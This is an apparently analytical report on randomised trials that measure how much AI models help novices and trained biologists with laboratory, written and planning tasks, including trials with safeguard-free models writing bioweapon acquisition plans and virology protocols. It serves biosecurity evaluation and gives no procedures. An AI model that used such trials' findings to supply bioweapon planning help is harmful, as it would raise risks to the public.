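Researchers can use far fewer participants if everyone does some tasks with AI and some without. Each person is then compared with themselves, so stable differences in ability cancel out. If scores under the two conditions have a correlation of *r*, the trial needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as one that puts each person in a single arm. With a correlation of 0.6, that is a fifth as many, or about 140 people instead of 710.

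This calculation assumes that each person's score under each condition is as reliable as it would have been in the ordinary trial, so everyone may have to do twice as many tasks. The tasks must also be similar in difficulty, and the ones each person does with AI must be chosen at random. The order needs randomising too, because people get tired or improve with practice.

The main weakness of this design is that people remember what they learn from a model. Someone who learns the right technical terms from a chatbot in the morning will search better without it in the afternoon. This would reduce the measured uplift, perhaps more for novices, who have more to learn. The design therefore suits short written tasks on unrelated subjects better than a laboratory trial lasting several weeks.

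#### Allowing for measurement error

A noisy measure of expertise makes the groups look more alike than they are. If novices gain 20 points and experts gain 10, but researchers put 10% of each group in the wrong category, the people labeled novices gain 19 points on average and those labeled experts gain 11. The measured interaction, which is the difference between the two groups' gains, is then 8 points instead of 10. When a test score is used instead of categories, the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the test's reliability. A search test with a reliability of 0.67 therefore needs about 1.5 times as many participants as a perfectly reliable one.

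If knowledge and search skill are correlated, noise in one score can also distort the estimated effect of the other. Suppose only knowledge affects uplift, but the knowledge test is short and unreliable. The search score will then partly reflect knowledge that the test missed, and search skill may seem to affect uplift when it doesn't.

One commenter on Gelman's 2023 post argued that even 16 times the sample would not be enough, because the treatment is also an imperfect measure. In an uplift study, some people in the AI arm barely use the model. If experts ignore it more often than novices do, part of the interaction reflects who chose to use the model rather than how much it helped those who used it.

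Misclassifying people can increase the number of participants a trial needs by hundreds. If 10% of each group were in the wrong category, a true difference of 0.63 points would look like 0.50, and a trial that puts each person in one arm would need about 1,110 people instead of 710. Testing each person both with and without AI could reduce the 1,110 to about 220, if each person's two scores correlate at 0.6 and little of what people learn from the model carries over.

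## Trials with novices and what they found about who benefits

Two studies published in 2026 gave novices similar AI models from mid-2025 and got very different results. In one, a laboratory trial, novices with AI did slightly better at most tasks than novices with only the internet, but the difference could be due to chance. In the other, which used written and computer-based problems, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy. Neither study gave AI to experts, so they can't show whether novices gain more than experts. The laboratory trial tested whether the benefit of AI depended on novices' experience, but it could reliably have detected only a very large difference.

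### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, randomly assigned 76 people to an internet-only arm and 77 to an AI arm. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, with no training except in safety and in using AI. The AI arm could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which arm each result came from.

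The main outcome in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* was success at all three of the trial's core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The difference is far from significant (p = 0.76), and with only nine successes in total, chance differences in one or two participants' results could have reversed it.

Results for the separate tasks mostly favoured AI:

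| Task | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (a warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| Final task | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, came closest (p = 0.059), and participants with AI succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% to 63%) and significant (p = 0.025). But that comparison is less reliable, because having AI may have affected who kept attending. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which give smaller p values than the usual two-sided ones when the result is in the expected direction.

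Because so few people succeeded at the harder tasks, the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). AI probably helped a little, but a doubling of success or a small harm is also possible.

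Before the results came out, a panel of biologists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. The predicted gain of 15 percentage points is well above the upper limit of the trial's confidence interval, 6.9 points, but the predicted ratio of 2.25 is just inside the Bayesian interval. The panel clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but the trial is weaker evidence that the panel was wrong about the factor by which AI would increase their success rate.

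The same few people tended to succeed at several tasks. In the internet-only arm, 14 participants completed the second core task and nine completed the third. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, one or two people would have completed both, but five did. In the AI arm, about two would have completed both by chance, and four did. The researchers' models also predicted the results much better when they allowed for differences between participants. Something about the participants clearly mattered, whether it was ability, persistence or attendance.

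### Which novices gained more in the laboratory

The researchers tested four possible moderators on only the cell culture task, because too few people succeeded at the harder ones. Each result is a ratio of odds ratios per standard deviation of the trait, so a ratio below 1 means people with less of the trait gained more from AI.

| Trait | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval | p value |
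|---|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| AI experience | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 | 0.27 to 1.65 | 0.38 |

None of the four is significant. But a ratio of 0.68 for biology experience would be important if it were accurate. Combining it with the success rates in each arm gives roughly these chances of success at cell culture:

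| Experience score (out of 30) | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 | 51% | 73% | 22 points |
| About 5 (average) | 55% | 69% | 14 points |
| About 9 | 60% | 64% | 4 to 5 points |

On these figures, complete beginners would gain about five times as many points as people with a little experience. But the confidence interval extends to 1.36, and at that value people with a little experience would gain more.

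The interval also shows how large a difference the trial could have detected. Odds ratios have symmetrical confidence intervals on a logarithmic scale, and a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide. The standard error is therefore:

(ln 1.36 − ln 0.34) / 3.92 = 0.35

The trial had at least 80% power to detect a moderating effect of biology experience only if the ratio was above about 2.7 or below about 0.37. These limits correspond to 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.99 on the logarithmic scale.

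A ratio of odds ratios of 0.37 would be extreme. AI's overall odds ratio for cell culture was about 1.8, so at that ratio AI would multiply the odds of success by nearly 5 for people one standard deviation below the average and reduce the odds by a third for people one standard deviation above it. If the true ratio were 0.68, the trial would have had only about a 19% chance of a significant result. The paper's analyses found no subgroups with substantially different effects, but this is therefore only weak evidence that all novices gain equally.

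#### A narrow range of experience

Power was low partly because the participants had similar levels of experience. On the 30-point experience score, 84% scored 10 or less. Researchers can't estimate well how uplift changes with experience when so few participants have much of it.

A trial with the same kind of participants would need roughly 1,000 people to detect a ratio of 0.68 with 80% power. If the participants' scores were twice as spread out and each extra point had the same effect, about 250 would be enough. Recruiting some people with a year or two of laboratory work would therefore help much more than recruiting another hundred beginners.

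The narrow range also means the result can't be applied to experts. A trained biologist who scored 25 would be more than four standard deviations above the trial's average. Extending the confidence interval that far would give a ratio anywhere from 0.01 to nearly 4, so AI could ruin her work or help her far more than it helped the novices.

#### The other three traits

The result for AI experience is the closest to statistical significance. People who reported more experience with AI seemed to gain less from it, which is surprising because practice with chatbots might be expected to help. The AI training that everyone had before the trial may have helped beginners catch up, or the result could be due to chance.

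Reasoning ability predicted success better than any other trait. Each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test was associated with nearly double the odds of success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.91). The results show no sign that AI made up for weaker reasoning, but the interval is too wide to rule this out.

The ratio for YouTube searches says little about search skill, because the number of searches is a post-treatment variable.

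The researchers also checked whether people who used AI more did better. Usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Heavier use had an odds ratio of 1.39 for success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. The researchers treat this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use brings more success, but the interval is compatible with quite a strong relationship.

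### Written and computer-based problems

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, ran the other large study with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and researchers from two universities. Zhang and colleagues describe two cohorts, which did different work:

- Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions from six benchmarks over two months. They alternated between working with AI and without it.
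- Forty-seven people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did long computer-based tasks. Most did one task each, either with AI or without it.

With AI, participants' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper describes participants with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but an odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of success rates, which is about 3.4 here and still a large uplift.

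AI also made participants more confident and somewhat better at judging whether they were right. When they reported 100% confidence, their accuracy averaged about 0.45 with AI and 0.35 without it. Novices with AI were therefore wrong more often than not even when they felt certain, which supports the idea that they still find checking difficult.

Comparing the two cohorts can't show whether a scientific background affects uplift, because each did different tasks and any difference in uplift might be due to the tasks. The written results also depend on just ten people, too few to represent novices in general. Some participants already had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may get more out of AI than a typical beginner would.

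### Why beating experts is different from gaining more

Novices with AI beat the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one. Zhang and colleagues give full figures for two, a test on human pathogens and one on problem-solving in virology. The last column below shows the score experts would need with AI to gain as many points as the novices did, and is not from the study.

| | Novices, internet only | Experts without AI | Novices with AI | Experts with AI, for an equal gain |
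|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens test | 0.104 | 0.310 | 0.413 | 0.619 |
| Virology test | 0.051 | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.448 |

Novices with AI caught up with unaided experts on both tests. The study had no experts using AI, so nobody knows whether novices gained more than experts would have. That depends on whether experts with AI would score below the figures in the last column.

Experts could plausibly have gained either less or more from AI than novices did. On the human pathogens test, AI models working alone averaged 0.411. If experts with AI had copied a typical model's answers, they would have gained about 0.10, a third of the novices' gain. If they had instead combined the model's knowledge with their own and reached 0.65, they would have gained more than the novices.

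The catch-up result is also less certain than it looks, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on these tests. Experts could use any resource except AI and colleagues, so with more time they could have looked up more. The scores of novices without AI barely changed as they worked, but extra time might have helped experts more because they know what to look for.

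According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), however, the experts who set the baseline for the virology test answered questions in their own specialties. Beating them is therefore more impressive than beating biologists in general, even with the advantage in time.

Experts outscored novices with AI on only one of the four tests, which covered molecular biology (0.325 versus 0.253). The best model alone scored higher than both groups, so the novices would have beaten the experts by submitting its answers unchanged.

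### The task that came with the key paper

AI gave no measurable advantage on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology task for the technical cohort. Every participant received the scientific paper the task was based on. People without AI averaged 0.582, and people with AI averaged 0.534.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper removed the need to search the literature and turned the task into one of interpretation. If they are right, people who can find such papers without help should gain less from AI on other tasks than poor searchers do. One participant without AI similarly wrote that a model seemed less necessary on this task than on others because there was less to look up.

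The cohort probably isn't the explanation. People with the same technical background also did three shorter coding tasks without a key paper, and AI significantly raised scores on two of them. On one, the average rose from 0.167 to 0.778. (On the third, nobody in either group scored at all, so it couldn't reveal any uplift.)

But the evidence is weak, because only about 15 people did the virology task. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −0.27 to 0.18, which would rule out a gain close to the 0.61 on the coding task but not a moderate one. The virology task also differed from the others in length and subject. The group with AI did better on one of its six parts, worse on three and the same on another.

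Other results from the same study suggest that AI does more than find information. Participants with AI mentioned correcting major errors more often, by an estimated 37 percentage points, but how often they did their own research did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that corrections explain more of the uplift than information gathering does. However, the estimate comes from a language model's coding of participants' notes, and its confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points. When asked what had helped most, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts, 25% finding information and only 12% spotting errors.

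A better test would randomise access to the paper as well as to AI. Researchers could give a quarter of the participants both, a quarter only the paper, a quarter only AI, and a quarter neither. If AI raised scores by 30 points without the paper and by 5 with it, the paper would make most of AI's help unnecessary. Measuring search skill beforehand would show whether good searchers without the paper resemble people who were given it.

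### Smaller trials with novices

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three people with AI and one without it completed the three-day task on their first attempt. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four with AI and three without. A final chemical test confirmed success for three people with AI and two without.

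All of these differences favour AI, but none is convincing. If AI had no effect and four of the ten people were always going to succeed at the first attempt, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI arm about 26% of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck so that the researchers could watch each stage of the task, but this probably made the two arms' results more alike.

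The pilot was more useful for showing how novices use AI. In an early version, volunteers talked to a model that could see their equipment through a camera. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that didn't have one, which caused a lot of confusion. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to fix the problem, but some volunteers found that its detailed answers slowed them down. An experienced biologist would probably have ignored the mistaken instruction and most of the detail.

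Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI. The tasks may have been too easy to show a difference (a ceiling effect), which is the opposite of the problem with Active Site's core tasks.

In 2025 Anthropic also ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. People with Claude 4 models, particularly Claude Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies' safety practices, reports that each group had only 8 to 10 people, that Anthropic recruited them through two contracting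 firms, and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Groups of that size have 80% power only for differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so a clear result implies a big effect. But they are too small to split by experience or search skill, so neither Anthropic's trials nor the Los Alamos pilot can show which novices gained most.

### Why AI seems to help less in the laboratory

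AI probably does help novices more with written work than with laboratory work, though the difference is smaller than the headlines suggest. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI multiplied novices' accuracy by about 3.4, with a range of roughly 2.4 to 5.3 when converted from the confidence interval for the odds ratio. Active Site's estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 that barely overlaps the first.

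Differences between the models can't explain much of this gap, because participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for at least part of the time, Claude Opus 4. The participants differed more, since those in Active Site's study were mostly science undergraduates, while those who answered the written questions mostly came from the humanities and social sciences. If less training means more uplift, that could explain some of the gap, but no trial has given both kinds of novice the same tasks.

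The kind of work also matters. A person can simply copy a model's correct answer to a written question, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the instructions by hand and notice when something looks wrong. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that written tests miss physical obstacles like these.

The internet may also be more useful in the laboratory than on written and computer-based problems, leaving AI less of an advantage. Participants in both arms of Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show a beginner what a technique should look like, which is hard to convey in text, and both arms could watch the same videos. The internet-only arm's 55% success rate at cell culture was much higher than the researchers had expected. By contrast, people without AI got only about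 5% of the written and computer-based problems right, which left far more room for a model to help.

People in a laboratory can also learn from failure. Active Site's participants could attempt each task as often as they liked and could see when an attempt had failed, whereas someone answering a written question without AI may never find out that the answer is wrong. Participants in the internet-only arm may therefore have solved by trial and error some of the problems that a model would have solved sooner. The results for cell culture fit this explanation, since participants with AI needed fewer attempts and less time.

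If this is right, the size of the laboratory uplift depends partly on how long a trial lasts. A six-day head start could decide who finishes if the deadline is shorter. With more time, more of the internet-only arm might catch up at cell culture, and the AI arm might go on to complete the harder tasks, where it led in the early steps. Active Site intends to repeat the trial as models improve, and suggests that the same method could test people with more training, such as doctoral students.

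## Trials with trained biologists and mixed groups

Trained biologists can gain a lot from AI on written work. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, people with biology doctorates wrote significantly better laboratory protocols with AI than with the internet alone. No novices took part, so the trial can't show whether experts gain more or less than novices. In later comparisons by Anthropic, specialists and biologists from other fields did about equally well with AI. Everyone in those comparisons used AI, so the results don't show how much it helped either group.

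Anthropic reports these trials in its system cards, which describe the tests it runs on each new model. These are the main ones since late 2025:

| Model tested | Participants | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | PhD biologists writing a virology protocol | 10 people | 11 people |
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview (April 2026) | PhD biologists writing a virology protocol | 10 and 12 people | 6 people |
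| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | PhD biologists planning a scenario | 10 people | None reported |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | A biologist, an operations expert and an AI expert in each team | 5 teams | None reported |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Specialists or generalists, each with an AI expert | 6 pairs | None reported |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Specialists or generalists, each with an AI expert | 5 pairs | None reported |
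| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Teams working on one of two scenarios | 16 people per scenario | None reported |

The biologists in the 2026 protocol trial and the Mythos Preview scenario trial had no background in biological weapons or biodefence. Anthropic calls the three-person teams "non-expert". A doctorate makes these participants experts in a broad sense, but they are closer to well-trained beginners at the task itself.

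Anthropic concentrates on people with doctorates because it already treats its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the company's assessments therefore focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work.

### Biologists writing a virology protocol

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the most informative of these trials. Participants had 16 hours, over up to three days, to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published procedure. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical checks, and failing any one of these would make the whole procedure fail.

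| Group | Size | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six people who had only the internet, which is the relevant comparison for uplift. The drop from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 is a difference between two AI models, so it doesn't measure uplift.

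The size of the AI group's advantage is less clear. Reported averages for the trial are 64% of the marks with AI and 37% with the internet alone, but *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 27% for the control group. Both control figures could be right, because Anthropic's chart also includes the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group. In that trial, people with AI scored 1.97 times as high as people without it.

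Comparing 12 people with 6 gives 80% power only if the true difference is about 1.4 standard deviations or more. The significant result therefore suggests a large uplift, although small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned people to the groups at random.

The comparison between models also has problems. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people with the older Opus 4.5, which is unexpected if the newer model is better. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group used a version without safeguards but doesn't say whether the Opus 4.6 group did. If Opus 4.6 refused some requests, that could partly explain the group's higher failure count, just as refusals could partly explain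 the students' results in OpenAI's 2024 study.

#### Why fewer failures may not mean more successes

No one in the trial produced a complete protocol, and the best protocols still had two critical failures. A protocol with four failures is better than one with seven, but it still wouldn't work.

Suppose that the 18 checks are equally hard and independent of one another. Someone who fails 6.6 on average then has a 63% chance of passing each check and a 0.03% chance of passing all 18. At 4.3 failures, the chance of passing all 18 is 0.7%, and at 1.8 failures, the level that Anthropic had said it would consider notable, it is 15%. These figures are rough, because real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols. But they show that several generations of models could steadily improve people's scores while almost nobody succeeds, and that success could then become much more common over one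 or two further generations.

#### The model did as well without the biologists

Mythos Preview alone made slightly fewer critical failures than the biologists using it. Its five runs scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the people who had the model, so the typical biologist added little to what the model could do alone on this task.

If a novice could get the same protocol from the model and submit it unchanged, the novice would score about as well as a PhD biologist with AI. Without AI, novices would presumably score lower than PhD biologists, so their uplift would be larger. However, the model had extra tools when it worked alone, and a novice might not know how to set these up. The results from Zhang and colleagues also showed that novices don't always copy a model's answer when it would help them.

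### Specialists and generalists with the same model

In June 2026 Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. It paired each of six PhD biologists with an expert in using language models, and gave each pair the model and 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the problem. The other three were general microbiologists.

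Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign from any single test that the model might be near its higher threshold, and suggested that access to the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

This may be true, but six teams are too few to establish it. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would still take the top two places 20% of the time. With three teams on each side, the exercise had 80% power only for differences of about 2.3 standard deviations or more, so even a substantial advantage for either group could have gone undetected.

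In September Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better overall, but the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Anthropic says the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Frontier Design, the firm that ran the exercise, concluded that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, while specialists kept a modest edge because they spotted technical details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that was missing from the model's output.

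The two exercises are reasonable evidence that specialists with AI are not far ahead of generalists with AI on this task. They don't show that generalists gained more from AI, because Anthropic didn't measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. If the two groups score the same with AI, the generalists' extra uplift must equal the lead specialists would have had without AI. For example, if specialists would have led by 30 points using only the internet, they gained 30 points less from AI than generalists did. If they would have led by only 5 points, perhaps because 16 hours is too short for anyone to write a good plan, they gained only 5 points less.

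Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating for Mythos 5.1 said the task would have been impossible without AI, and graders estimated that the plans made with Mythos 5 would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But neither judgement distinguishes between specialists and generalists, and a world-leading expert might have needed far fewer days than a microbiologist new to the subject.

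Estimates of time saved are also hard to compare between exercises. Graders estimated that Mythos 5.2 saved 15 working days, about a fifth of the estimate for Mythos 5 in June, probably because the tasks were different.

#### Biology knowledge and skill with AI

Because every biologist worked with an AI expert, the exercises can't separate each person's contribution. The generalists may have done well because the model supplied the missing plant biology, or because their partners knew how to use it well. A microbiologist working alone might have asked worse questions and fallen behind. Anthropic says that, in its experience, getting the best scientific work from a model still takes substantial expertise in both science and the use of language models, and that results get worse quickly when users steer the model badly.

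The generalists had doctorates in microbiology, so they could read a technical paper and recognize a sound experiment. A person with no training in biology might have gained much less from the same partner and model.

An exercise that varied all three factors would have eight kinds of team: specialists or generalists, with or without an AI expert, using the model or only the internet. Anthropic's exercises covered two of the eight. If it could add only two more, the most useful would be teams of specialists and teams of generalists with the same partners but no model, because they would show the size of *G*.

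### Evidence that expertise still matters

Other results in the same system cards suggest that people with more expertise get better results from a model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in chemistry with seven PhD chemists who had the model and three who had only the internet. It reports significant uplift for the first group, and that the model performed better on scientific tasks when its user had more expertise. With only three people in the control group, the trial couldn't test whether the uplift itself varied with expertise.

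Anthropic also asks specialists to probe each model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means using it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview and gave it a median rating of 2. Two of the biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Biologists also gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2. Of three chemists, two rated that model about as good as a knowledgeable expert, but the third gave it a 0.

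These ratings measure the quality of the help, not how much the user gains from it. Help rated 3 gives a novice the equivalent of a specialist adviser, but it gives a specialist a second opinion, so the same rating could correspond to very different uplifts.

Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently observed that it helped most with subjects the user knew least about. This is useful evidence because each expert was comparing familiar and unfamiliar subjects, while their general ability and skill with AI stayed the same. But one expert warned that the impression may be partly an illusion, because people are worse at recognising errors outside their own field, so a flawed answer can look helpful.

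Reports on Mythos 5.1 support the warning. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's science fellows, who also tried to design plans with the model, said they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful answers. In the tests of Mythos 5.2, the highest-rated report came from a team of experts in the scenario's subject, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes.

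In a 2025 experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, people with graduate training in biology tried to predict the consequences of a development outside their field. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without it, but the difference was not significant. Some of those using AI were misled by facts the models had invented, which people who knew the field might not have believed.

The mixed results make sense if AI is better at supplying missing knowledge than at checking its own work. A generalist gains the facts a specialist already knew, but the specialist is still better at noticing the AI's errors. Their written plans could then get similar average scores but differ in how often they contain a fatal mistake. Anthropic's comparisons of specialists and generalists would be more informative if it also published each team's critical failures.

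### RAND's study of mixed teams

RAND's 2024 study was an early test of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Twelve teams of three people had up to seven weeks for the task. RAND tried to give each team someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Four teams could use only the internet, and the other eight could also use one of two models.

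Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly above them, but neither difference was significant. With four teams compared to eight, though, the study had 80% power only for differences of at least about 1.7 standard deviations in team scores. The models sometimes refused to help, so the study measured uplift with their safeguards in place.

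The study's design can't isolate AI's effect on novices, though people sometimes cite it as evidence about them. RAND deliberately made the twelve teams similar, so it couldn't test whether teams with more biology expertise gained more. If a team's plan improved with AI, the model might have taught the non-biologists some biology or saved the biologist time, and the team's score would look the same either way. The same limitation applies to Anthropic's three-person teams.

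Mixed teams are more realistic because a real group of attackers could also combine people with different skills. They are a good way to estimate what such a group could do, but researchers have to vary the mix of skills to learn who benefits from AI. RAND came closest to this by adding one team of people skilled with language models.

### Comparing experts in one trial with novices in another

Since no recent trial includes both groups with and without AI, it is tempting to take the experts' gain from one trial and the novices' gain from another. The closest match is probably between Anthropic's protocol trial and the virology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues:

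| | Novices (Zhang and colleagues) | PhD biologists (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate virology questions | One long virology protocol |
| Models | Several from mid-2025 | Mythos Preview, from 2026 |
| Scoring | Share of questions right | Share of marks on a rubric |
| Internet only | 5.1% | 37% |
| With AI | 27.7% | 64% |
| Gain in points | 22.6 | 27 |
| Ratio of scores | 5.4 | 1.7 |

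The experts gained slightly more percentage points, but the novices improved by a much larger ratio. If the experts' control group really scored 27%, their gain would be 37 points and their ratio 2.4. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of expertise, because the trials also differ in almost every other way.

The scoring method alone could reverse which group appears to gain more from AI. The rubric gives partial credit, so a biologist can earn marks for routine steps even if the protocol as a whole wouldn't work. If the graders had marked each protocol only as right or wrong, every participant would have scored zero with or without AI, so the experts' uplift would have been zero and novices would have appeared to gain far more.

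Results also depend on the model. In the protocol trial, people with Mythos Preview had about a third fewer critical failures than people with Opus 4.6, which is only slightly older. The novice study used even older models, so some of the experts' gain may come from a better model.

Standardised gains can be misleading when comparing PhD biologists with novices. Researchers often divide each gain by the standard deviation of the scores to put different tests on a common scale, but biologists' scores may vary less than novices' scores. If both groups gain 10 points, but the standard deviation is 10 for the biologists and 20 for the novices, the biologists' standardised gain is 1.0, twice the novices' 0.5.

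Adding the missing group to an existing study would cost less than running a new one. Zhang and colleagues already have results for novices with and without AI and for experts without it, so they could give a new group of experts the same tests and models. They would also need a new internet-only expert group, because the original experts had less time for each question. Anthropic could give its protocol task to novices, with the same rubric and 16 hours.

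OpenAI's 2024 randomised test of GPT-4o seems to be the last trial by a major developer to include both experts and novices. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute don't appear to have run any newer randomised trials with expert biologists. There also seems to be no laboratory trial comparing trained biologists who have AI with colleagues who have only the internet. It is therefore unclear whether the uplift Anthropic found on written tasks would carry over to practical work, where novices in Active Site's trial gained much less than novices did on written problems.

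### Whether expert or novice uplift matters more

Some people who work on these risks argue that researchers should worry about experts first, because experts are already close to being able to do dangerous work and a little help could be enough, while novices would need much more. On this view, trials with novices give a late warning, since a model that can help a novice do all of the work will have been able to help a trained biologist for some time.

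The Mythos Preview results fit the idea that experts get further with AI. Specialists who tested the model consistently produced scenarios that they considered largely feasible, while none of the ten PhD biologists without a background in weapons or defence produced a plan free of critical shortcomings. But these results don't show who gains most from AI. Anthropic assumes that such specialists could find a credible route without the model. If so, it may have saved them time without letting them do anything new.

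The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Even if AI makes only a tiny share of novices capable, that could be a lot of people, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who wants to cause harm. Experts may also be easier to monitor, since many work in institutions that control access to laboratories and materials.

An invented example shows how both sides can be right at different times. Suppose there are 10,000 experts and a million novices. A person needs an ability score of 100 to complete a dangerous task, and experts average 80 while novices average 50. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and AI adds the same number of points to everyone's score.

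| Points added by AI | Experts able to do the task | Novices able to do the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 228 | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 | 1,587 | 32 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 1,350 |
| 30 | 8,413 | 22,750 |

The first 10 points make about 1,360 more experts capable but only 32 more novices, so anyone tracking only novices would see almost no change. The last 10 points add about 3,400 experts and 21,400 novices. Novices become the larger group because there are so many of them, even though AI never helps them more than it helps experts.

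If AI helps novices more, capable novices outnumber capable experts sooner. When AI adds 20 points for experts and 30 for novices, 5,000 experts and 22,750 novices can do the task. If experts instead gain 30 points and novices 20, 8,413 experts and 1,350 novices can do it. A 10-point interaction effect in either direction therefore determines which group is the larger danger, and the existing trials aren't precise enough to detect a difference of that size.

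## Evidence from medicine, software and office work

Studies outside biology cover more people and a wider range of skill. In routine office work, less skilled people usually gain more from AI. The medical trials, which are closer to biology, had mixed results. In one, medical students gained a lot from GPT-4o, while in another, members of the public did worse with the same model than with their usual sources. Much of the difference may be due to who had to describe the problem to the model.

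### Members of the public and medical students

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose what care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website.

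When given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All groups chose the right care in roughly 43% of cases.

Users missed some of the benefit of the models' knowledge because they described the symptoms badly. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answers. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those that users finally listed, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

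Before the task, Bean and colleagues asked participants about their medical expertise, internet habits and experience with AI. They describe their tests of these traits as checks for confounding, which are meant to determine whether a trait explains the difference between the study arms. Such checks do not show whether the difference is larger for some people than for others.

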